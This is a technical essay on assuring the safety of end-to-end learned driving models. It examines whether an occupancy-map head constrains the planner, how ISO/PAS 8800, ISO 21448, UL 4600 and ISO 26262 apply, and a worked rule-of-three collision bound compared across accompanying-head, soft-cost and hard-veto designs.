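The AI component's stated share of the acceptable risk is the hardest part to justify. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. The paper argues that this isn't the case for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. UL Solutions, which sells safety assessments, also calls it an open question how to derive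 a machine learning model's acceptable performance from a vehicle-level criterion.

A bypass path makes this problem worse. Let m be the share of pedestrians the head misses, h₁ the rate at which the car hits the pedestrians it missed, and h₀ the rate for those it located. The overall rate is

H = m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₀

If the planner gets its information about pedestrians only from the head, reducing m should reduce H. If the planner doesn't use the head's output, a developer can retrain the head's own layers until m is nearly zero without changing any planned path. H would stay the same, so no value of m would ensure that the vehicle meets its target. The developer might still measure a much higher h₁ than h₀, which would look like proof that the planner uses the head, because an encoder that loses a pedestrian tends to make both the head and the planner miss that pedestrian.

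Testing the requirement also requires data in which pedestrians are labelled. Koopman told Yoshida that end-to-end learning lets companies do without the people they hire to label objects. A company that saves money by not labelling objects won't have the data it needs to test an occupancy head.

### The chain from cause to hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires a safety analysis. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's model of how AI failures arise: a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which produces an AI error, which can spread through the system. In the earlier example of the pedestrian in a dark coat, the coat is the triggering condition, and the 0.02 that the head gives her cell is an AI error. In a model laid out like PARA-Drive, that error can't spread to the planner, so an analyst who drew an arrow between them would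 misdescribe the system.

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA interpret the clauses on this chain as calling for evidence from interventions, not just correlations. They acknowledge that other readings would lead to criteria that favour no particular method. If their reading is right, a detection score doesn't provide the kind of evidence the analysis needs, but editing the occupancy map and rerunning the planner does.

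One paper derives 19 criteria from three ISO standards and a University of York guide, and assesses which of six explanation methods could satisfy each one in principle. For identifying hazards, a causal graph scored 8 out of 8, and the best method without causal structure scored 3. Occupancy maps weren't among the six, but by the same logic, a map alone would fall short because it doesn't show how occupied space affects the car's path.

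Evidence of the right type can still have the wrong content. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted a causal graph to the behaviour of a vision-language driving model on 1,996 recorded clips with added disturbances such as fog, darkness and blur. At their main statistical threshold, the graph connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the path. Identifying the root cause from the model's later signals worked no better than always guessing the most common one (30.4% against 30.8%).

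In the same data, among the quarter of disturbed cases with the largest path changes, only 48.4% had any change in the written rationale. In one case, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal, but the rationale stayed the same.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property in another informative annex. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks of the standards compared, and that its recommended remedies include redundancy and robustness testing. Under a loose definition of explainability, though, an occupancy map could make a model more explainable even if the planner did not use it. A developer should therefore not offer explainability as a substitute for evidence that the plan depends on the map.

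### ISO 21448: triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

A car can hit a pedestrian even when its electronics and software all work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers this kind of risk. It traces such hazards to two sources: poor specification of what the vehicle should do, and poor specification or performance of the electronic elements that do it. The occupancy head could fall under the second source, as part of an element that performs badly in low sun.

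*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) counts nine normative clauses, from specification and design to monitoring cars in use. Clause 7 matters most here because it calls for developers to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. Developers also sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups. One of these, "Area 3", contains the hazardous scenarios that nobody has found yet.

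*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* notes that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, although ISO/PAS 8800 builds on concepts from one of ISO 21448's annexes. ISO 21448 also sets few requirements for internal structure. According to *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025), ISO 26262 requires developers to trace software safety requirements to the software architecture, while ISO 21448 calls traceability only "desirable".

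Suppose a team searches for triggering conditions by looking for scenes where the occupancy head misses a pedestrian. It finds low sun, dark clothing and partial cover by a van. How much the team can learn about the car from this list depends on the planner, as the four possible outcomes show.

| | Head locates her | Head misses her |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | No weakness found | Weakness in the head, but no hazard in this scenario |
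| Car does not stop | Planning weakness that a search for head errors overlooks | Correct the map and rerun: if the car still doesn't stop, fixing the head alone won't help |

If the planner can work without the head's output, the lower-left cell may contain many of the dangerous scenarios. Holtz and colleagues suspected that their planner had memorised certain landmarks. A similar landmark would be a triggering condition for the car but would cause no errors in the occupancy map, so the team's list would not include it.

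A search that evaluates the car's movement avoids this gap. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects. A simulator runs them, and the framework flags an area 3 scenario when the navigation software crosses a safety boundary. Once flagged, the scenario belongs with the known hazards. This search needs no occupancy map, though a map could help to choose what to simulate next, for example by identifying scenes where the path runs through occupied cells.

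*When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to a vision-language driving model in a similar way, by measuring how the planner behaves as sensor noise increases. A single noise limit for all driving was too strict for four of the six scenarios tested, so the paper sets a limit for each scenario. It also caps the share of severe failures, because two disturbances with the same average path error can differ in risk if one causes many small errors and the other a few large ones. However, the severity figure counts only cases in which the noise changed the model's rationale. Priyadershi and colleagues found that rationales often stay the same when the path changes a lot, so this figure could leave out many silent failures.

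ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The new edition was a working draft by July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue.

### UL 4600: a claim with evidence for and against

UL 4600 applies to the largest unit of the three, which UL (2023) calls the "item" rather than the vehicle because safety may also depend on infrastructure, support services or a cloud-based route planner. The standard assumes nobody supervises the driving, so it only partly fits a driver-assistance system whose driver must stay alert. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) regards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and adds UL 4600 to help fill the gap.

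Under UL 4600, the developer has to produce a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) uses this term for a safety argument together with its evidence. The standard has long lists of prompts, which Koopman, one of its main contributors, described to Mobility Engineering as "all the 'Did you think of that?' things to consider". One prompt concerns black tyre marks on freshly paved black road, which an occupancy head might mistake for an obstacle.

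A developer can't address a prompt just by excluding the condition it names from those in which the car may drive. In UL's example, the safety case for a car that isn't supposed to drive in snow still has to cover snow that wasn't forecast. Likewise, a developer who excludes night driving because the occupancy head is unreliable in the dark would have to cover unlit tunnels and trips that run past nightfall.

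Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021 for an earlier edition, explains that the standard requires no particular technology or design. Developers of an end-to-end model can therefore leave the occupancy head out of the safety case. If they include it, they might claim that the car will not drive into a pedestrian the head has located.

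| Step in the argument | Supporting evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The head locates pedestrians | Few misses on labelled recordings from the cars' operating area | Misses that cluster beside parked vans |
| The path responds to the map | The car stops when a tester adds a pedestrian to the map | The path stays the same, or changes as much for an irrelevant cell |
| Nothing else overrides the map | A check rejects every path through occupied cells | A logged drive through a cell that read 0.9 |

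This table is one way to apply the standard, which does not require this format. If the planner does not use the head's output, the claim fails at the second step, no matter how strong the evidence for the first step is.

An assessor may not notice the failure. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who can work for the developer's own company. According to Koopman, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. A safety case could look complete in such an audit if a claim about braking is traced to a well-documented detection test. The development team would have to find the bypass path, because it has the code and can run the interventions.

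### Why heads on one backbone are not independent

ISO 26262 rates safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer may split a strict requirement between redundant parts, each with a lower rating. For example, two parts rated B can together meet a requirement rated D. The parts must be independent, so that no single cause can make both fail. A developer might hope to apply this rule to a planner and an occupancy head if the car would hit a pedestrian only when both miss her.

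A shared encoder, or backbone, rules this out. If a street with a pedestrian and the same street without her produce identical features, every head must give the same output for both streets, however well the developer trained it. Let e be the chance that the encoder loses the pedestrian in this way. When it hasn't, let a and b be the chances that the planner and the occupancy head miss her through errors of their own. Even if those errors are independent of each other,

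P(both miss) = e + (1 − e)·a·b

Better heads reduce a and b, but the combined miss rate can never fall below e. If the encoder loses one pedestrian in 10,000, the two heads together still miss one in 10,000, even if both are perfect. The heads usually run on the same processor too, which is another source of common-cause failure. They also aren't independent in development, because retraining the encoder to fix the occupancy map can change the planned paths.

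The independence requirement applies only when the developer wants credit for redundancy. An occupancy head that is a stage in producing the plan, as in P3, doesn't need to be independent of the planner, but it has to meet the full safety requirement by itself.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to build independence into a single network. They propose a separate encoder for each type of sensor, so that laser features remain usable if the camera fails, and compare this to the redundant subsystems in ISO 26262. However, the encoders feed one shared latent space, so an error after that point affects every output. The implementation they outline separates the sensors even less, because it projects the laser points onto the camera image and passes the combined data through one vision transformer. They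 present a concept without experiments and leave it to future work to verify that the representations are independent.

### Can developers allocate requirements inside one network?

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) allocates safety requirements to modules inside an end-to-end driving model. It extends STPA, a method that treats a system as a control loop and examines how each command could be unsafe because it is absent, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Conventional STPA would treat the whole driving model as one controller. UniSTPA also analyses what passes between the model's perception, navigation, prediction and planning modules, and derives safety requirements from the results. The paper applies the method to a Level 3 highway system, from the collection of training data to use on the road.

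Such an analysis might identify it as unsafe for an occupancy module to report a pedestrian's cell as empty or to report the pedestrian too late, and set a requirement against each failure. Kou and colleagues limit the method to models whose modules have explicit interfaces. But named modules can still exchange mostly latent features, as they do in UniAD. The analysis can identify sensible requirements, but someone still has to test whether the trained planner uses the outputs they apply to.

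*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) is more sceptical. It observes that ISO 26262 assigns requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, and that the end-to-end models that perform best are the least suited to such lists. It therefore calculates bounds on the output of the whole network, working out from the trained weights how far the steering command can move when poor visibility changes the image within a given range. Suppose one unit computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the unit's output must lie between 0 and 0.4. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range that must contain the steering command.

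This result contradicts the claim that only black-box testing remains, since it uses the model's internals without needing any readable output. So far, the evidence comes from only two simulated roads, with one camera and steering as the only learned command. A narrow range also doesn't show that the steering is right, because a network that reliably steers towards the pedestrian would have one too. Guan and colleagues note that formal verification of large driving models remains much less developed than benchmarking.

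A safety case can also omit requirements on parts of the network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) organises its case for Wayve's single-network system by stage of development and by factors such as people and methods. A case organised this way can show that a company trained and tested its model carefully, but it gives an assessor no particular reason to trust an occupancy map.

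The disagreement is partly about what allocation means. Developers can write a requirement for any output with a defined meaning, such as an occupancy probability, but they can count it towards the vehicle's safety only if they know how the output affects the planned path. P3 computes its collision cost from the occupancy map, so a requirement on the map limits the planner's errors. In UniAD, the same requirement would support only the final correction step, and only for the two seconds that the map covers. In PARA-Drive, the occupancy head could meet the requirement perfectly without making any planned path safer.

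## A worked safety argument from one occupancy output

To use an occupancy map as evidence that a vehicle is safe, a developer has to derive a limit on collisions from the map's miss rate. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out in *The missing link* that earlier safety-case templates skip this step. One template includes sample claims about crashes per million miles and about the share of traffic lights a detector identifies, but gives no reasoning that connects the two.

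The numbers in this example are invented, except those credited to a named source. The claim is that the car will not hit a pedestrian who crosses its path if braking could still prevent the collision. Each such crossing is called an encounter.

### Splitting the collision probability

Let D mean that the map marks the pedestrian in time. The cells she covers must read at least 0.5 while the car still has room to stop, and they must stay marked until she is out of danger. Let F mean that the car hits her. Every collision happens either with D or without it, so

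P(F) = P(F given not D)·P(not D) + P(F given D)·P(D)

No probability exceeds 1. Replacing P(F given not D) and P(D) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives

P(F) ≤ P(not D) + P(F given D)

This inequality counts every unmarked pedestrian as a collision. That is pessimistic, because a planner with a bypass path may brake for her anyway, but it means the developer doesn't have to show that the planner and the map fail independently. To claim credit for braking without the map, the developer would have to measure how often the planner brakes for pedestrians the map misses. A head that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 provides only about three such cases in 30,000 encounters.

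### What a test without failures can show

The earlier calculation for fatal failures per mile also works for separate trials. If n independent trials produce no failure, the upper bound p on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications.

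The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run without failures would occur at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about the rate.

Suppose the developer checks the map on 30,000 labelled encounters and finds no misses. The bound on P(not D) is 3/30,000, or 0.0001. The developer then runs 3,000 closed-loop trials in which the map marks the pedestrian, and the car never hits her. The bound on P(F given D) is 3/3,000, or 0.001. The two bounds add up to 0.0011.

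Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%. The joint confidence is therefore at least 90%.

One miss in the recordings would raise the first bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.00016. The developer could retrain the head to fix the miss, but they could not then count the same recordings as a fresh test.

### Why this split saves nothing

If the developer had ignored the map and run 3,000 whole-system trials without a collision, the bound would have been 0.001 at 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, the rule becomes 2.3/n and the bound falls to 0.00077. Both bounds are lower than 0.0011, and neither requires the 30,000 labels.

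A head this accurate marks the pedestrian in nearly every closed-loop trial, so those trials were already close to a whole-system test, and the labels only added a second source of uncertainty. Quigley, Revie and Dawson warn in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Even with a perfect head, the bounds would still sum to 0.001.

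The split is useful when the developer can bound P(F given D) with less effort than by driving. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) give a simplified example in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, where a car drives along a straight road and brakes fully whenever its perception system places an object within a set distance. Because the braking rule is fixed, a collision requires a perception failure, so they can multiply the chance of that failure by the number of obstacles per kilometre.

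Showing that both figures are below 0.001, and collisions therefore below one per million kilometres, takes about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 kilometres of obstacle counts. These amounts give each test at least an 80% chance of success if the true figures are half that limit. Showing the same collision rate by driving alone, at the same 90% confidence, would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

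Salay and colleagues also use analysis instead of trials. In their case study, a car with a laser-based detector approaches a stopped vehicle. They calculate that the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash, because the tracker keeps the vehicle in its record through shorter gaps. They put the crash probability without those misses at approximately zero. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) also uses a detector's error rates to calculate the chance that a car meets a safety requirement. All three calculations require a controller that acts on the detector's output in a known way.

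### The sum for three designs

In a model laid out like PARA-Drive, the occupancy head runs in parallel with the planner, and its map has no effect on the path. The inequality still holds, but it would hold for any event D, even one unrelated to driving. The developer cannot infer the planner's behavior from the map, so the second term has to come from closed-loop trials, and the sum stays at 0.0011.

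Suppose the planner treats occupancy as a soft cost, adding ten times the occupancy reading to a path's cost as in the earlier three-path example, and code limits the learned part of the cost. The developer runs the 30,000 recorded encounters through the cost formula. In 29,400 of them, braking has the lowest cost whatever the learned part contributes within its limit. In the other 600, or 2%, the learned part could make the car keep its speed.

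The developer can now concentrate the 3,000 closed-loop trials on encounters like those 600. If none ends in a collision, this group adds only about 0.02 × 0.001 to the sum. For the rest, the developer tests the path-selection code on 300,000 maps and finds no errors.

This argument combines bounds on four quantities, which are the miss rate, the 2% share, the collision rate within that share and the error rate of the code. For 90% joint confidence, each bound must hold with 97.5% confidence, which changes the rule of three from 3/n to 3.7/n. The sum is then about 0.00016.

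A hard veto is a check after the planner that rejects every path through marked cells. If no path remains, the car brakes. The developer gives the check 300,000 maps, each with a path that crosses a marked pedestrian, and it rejects every path. This result bounds the second term at 0.00001, assuming another part of the safety case covers the brakes. These tests need no camera images, so they cost far less than closed-loop trials.

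| Design | Bound on P(not D) | Bound on P(F given D) | Sum at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanying head | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Soft cost | 0.00012 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 |
| Hard veto | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

A whole-system test would need about 21,000 trials without a collision to match the hard veto's result.

The developer could also bound the veto's failures by arguing that the check is free of faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel backed by one so simple that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. According to *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues), multiplying the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect gives a conservative bound on the probability that both fail, even if their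 failures are not independent. If the planner proposes a path through a marked pedestrian at most once in 1,000 encounters, and an assessor is 99% sure that the check has no faults, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

This reasoning can apply to a short program that compares a path with a map, but not to the network that produces the map, because no one can plausibly claim that a learned detector is perfect.

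The sum also leaves out false alarms, so the developer needs a separate claim about rear-end collisions caused by unnecessary braking. Vaicenavicius and colleagues leave false braking out of their example too, but acknowledge that it would be a hazard in practice.

### Bypass paths

A bypass path explains why better detection scores can't lower the accompanying head's sum of 0.0011 by much. It doesn't change the sum itself, because the closed-loop trials already test whatever the planner uses.

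In the soft-cost design, a network that adjusts the path after the planner has scored it, as in OccNet, can invalidate the result. The cost formula then no longer guarantees a stop in the 29,400 encounters. The trials on the other 2% provide little evidence about those encounters, so the developer would need 3,000 new trials drawn from all encounters, and the sum would return to about 0.0011.

The hard veto works despite any bypass before the check, because the check examines the finished path. A bypass after the check would defeat the veto, for example if a smoothing step moved the path back through marked cells.

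### Dependent trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the 30,000 encounters come from 300 street crossings, with 100 recordings at each, and the head either finds everyone at a crossing or misses everyone there. The developer then has only 300 independent trials, and the bound on P(not D) rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. This affects all three designs, and the veto's second term of 0.00001 is negligible by comparison.

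If the 3,000 closed-loop trials are variations on 30 scenes and the results within each scene are equally dependent, the second bound rises to about 0.1.

The case study by Salay and colleagues has a similar weakness because it treats missed detections as independent. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of frames, and from this they calculated a probability of at most 0.0001 that 14 misses would occur during one approach. They acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual car in frame after frame. If one car in 1,000 had a shape the detector never recognised, the true probability would be at least 0.001, ten times their bound.

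More testing may not solve this problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor can justify after a run without failures, given some doubt that the tests are independent. This confidence rises at first but eventually falls as the run continues. A very long run without failures could mean the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the test equipment misses failures.

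For a system that might be free of faults, confidence doesn't fall. It levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)·φ)

where θ is the initial confidence that the system has no faults, φ is the initial belief that trials tend to succeed or fail together, and b is the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out. With θ at 0.7, φ at 0.1 and a very small b, the limit is 87.5%. The developer of the veto would therefore need better evidence of independence, or a stronger analysis of the code, to reach 95%.

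### A change of conditions

Suppose the labelled encounters all took place in daylight, but 10% of the encounters in service happen at night, when the head misses one pedestrian in 500. Night driving alone then contributes 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 to P(not D), twice the bound for all conditions.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that to estimate the chance of failure in a random scenario, testers have to account for how often each kind of scenario occurs in service. Deliberately difficult tests may reveal more faults but leave the remaining risk unknown. Simulation adds further uncertainty, because a simulated pedestrian may be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

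The designs differ in how much testing the developer has to repeat. For night driving, the accompanying head needs new labelled encounters and new closed-loop trials. The soft cost also needs both, because lower occupancy readings at night may increase the 2% of cases where the formula doesn't guarantee a stop. The veto needs only new labelled encounters, because its code treats a marked cell the same way in the dark. If wet roads lengthen the stopping distance, the definition of "in time" changes and even the veto's argument needs revision.

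Retraining has similar effects. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its reliability bounds to periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment. With a hard veto, a developer can retrain the planner and keep both terms of the sum, provided the encoder, the head and the check stay the same.

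### Comparison with mileage

For a rate of one event per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives the earlier figure of about 300 million event-free miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figure as 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

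*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that such calculations ignore everything known about a car except how far it has driven. It argues that no one would build the car without taking precautions, and that these justify some initial confidence in it. The post still describes the calculation as useful for exposing overoptimistic claims.

The veto's bound of 0.00011 is per encounter, so the developer needs to know how often encounters occur. If they occur once per 1,000 miles, the bound allows one collision every nine million miles. If one in ten of those collisions were fatal, that would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) puts the country's rate for all kinds of crashes combined at 1.10. The argument is therefore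 far too weak for deployment. To reduce its bound by a factor of ten, the developer would need 300,000 labelled encounters and three million tests of the check.

The split doesn't reduce the number of encounters either. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, 30,000 encounters require 30 million miles of recordings, while the equivalent whole-system test needs 21,000 encounters, or 21 million miles. The advantage of the split is that human drivers can collect the recordings in cars with the same sensors, and the developer can rerun them on each new version of the head, as long as no one uses them for tuning. A whole-system test has to start again whenever the driving software changes. But the recordings are valid evidence only if the automated car approaches pedestrians much as the human drivers did.

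### Uses for a map that does not constrain the plan

An accompanying map can still help a developer find faults in the encoder, as PARA-Drive's heads can, and decide which examples to collect. Salay and colleagues divide their detector's misses by driving condition to see which condition adds most to the risk. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of their bound, even though the measured miss rate was slightly lower there than elsewhere (4.5% against 5.2%). They had only 67 crowded frames, so the uncertainty was large. Collecting more of these frames would be a better next step than retraining the detector.

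The map can also help engineers choose tests. They can search recordings for pedestrians whose cells flicker or receive low readings, then run those scenes closed-loop. The rule of three doesn't apply to the results, because the engineers selected the scenes for being difficult. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

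A monitoring program can record an alarm whenever the planned path crosses marked cells, without affecting the car. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. If the monitor only records its alarms, what happens next often shows whether they were right, unless the planner or a safety driver reacts in the meantime.

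The log should distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who ignored that difference after a single failure would underestimate by a factor of about 1,000 how many more failure-free decisions were needed. A developer could use the log to decide whether the monitor is ready to veto paths.

After a collision, investigators can use the stored map to decide where to look first. They can start with the sensors and the encoder if the pedestrian is missing from the map, and with the planner if she is marked. They can then intervene on the stored features to test whether the planner used her position.
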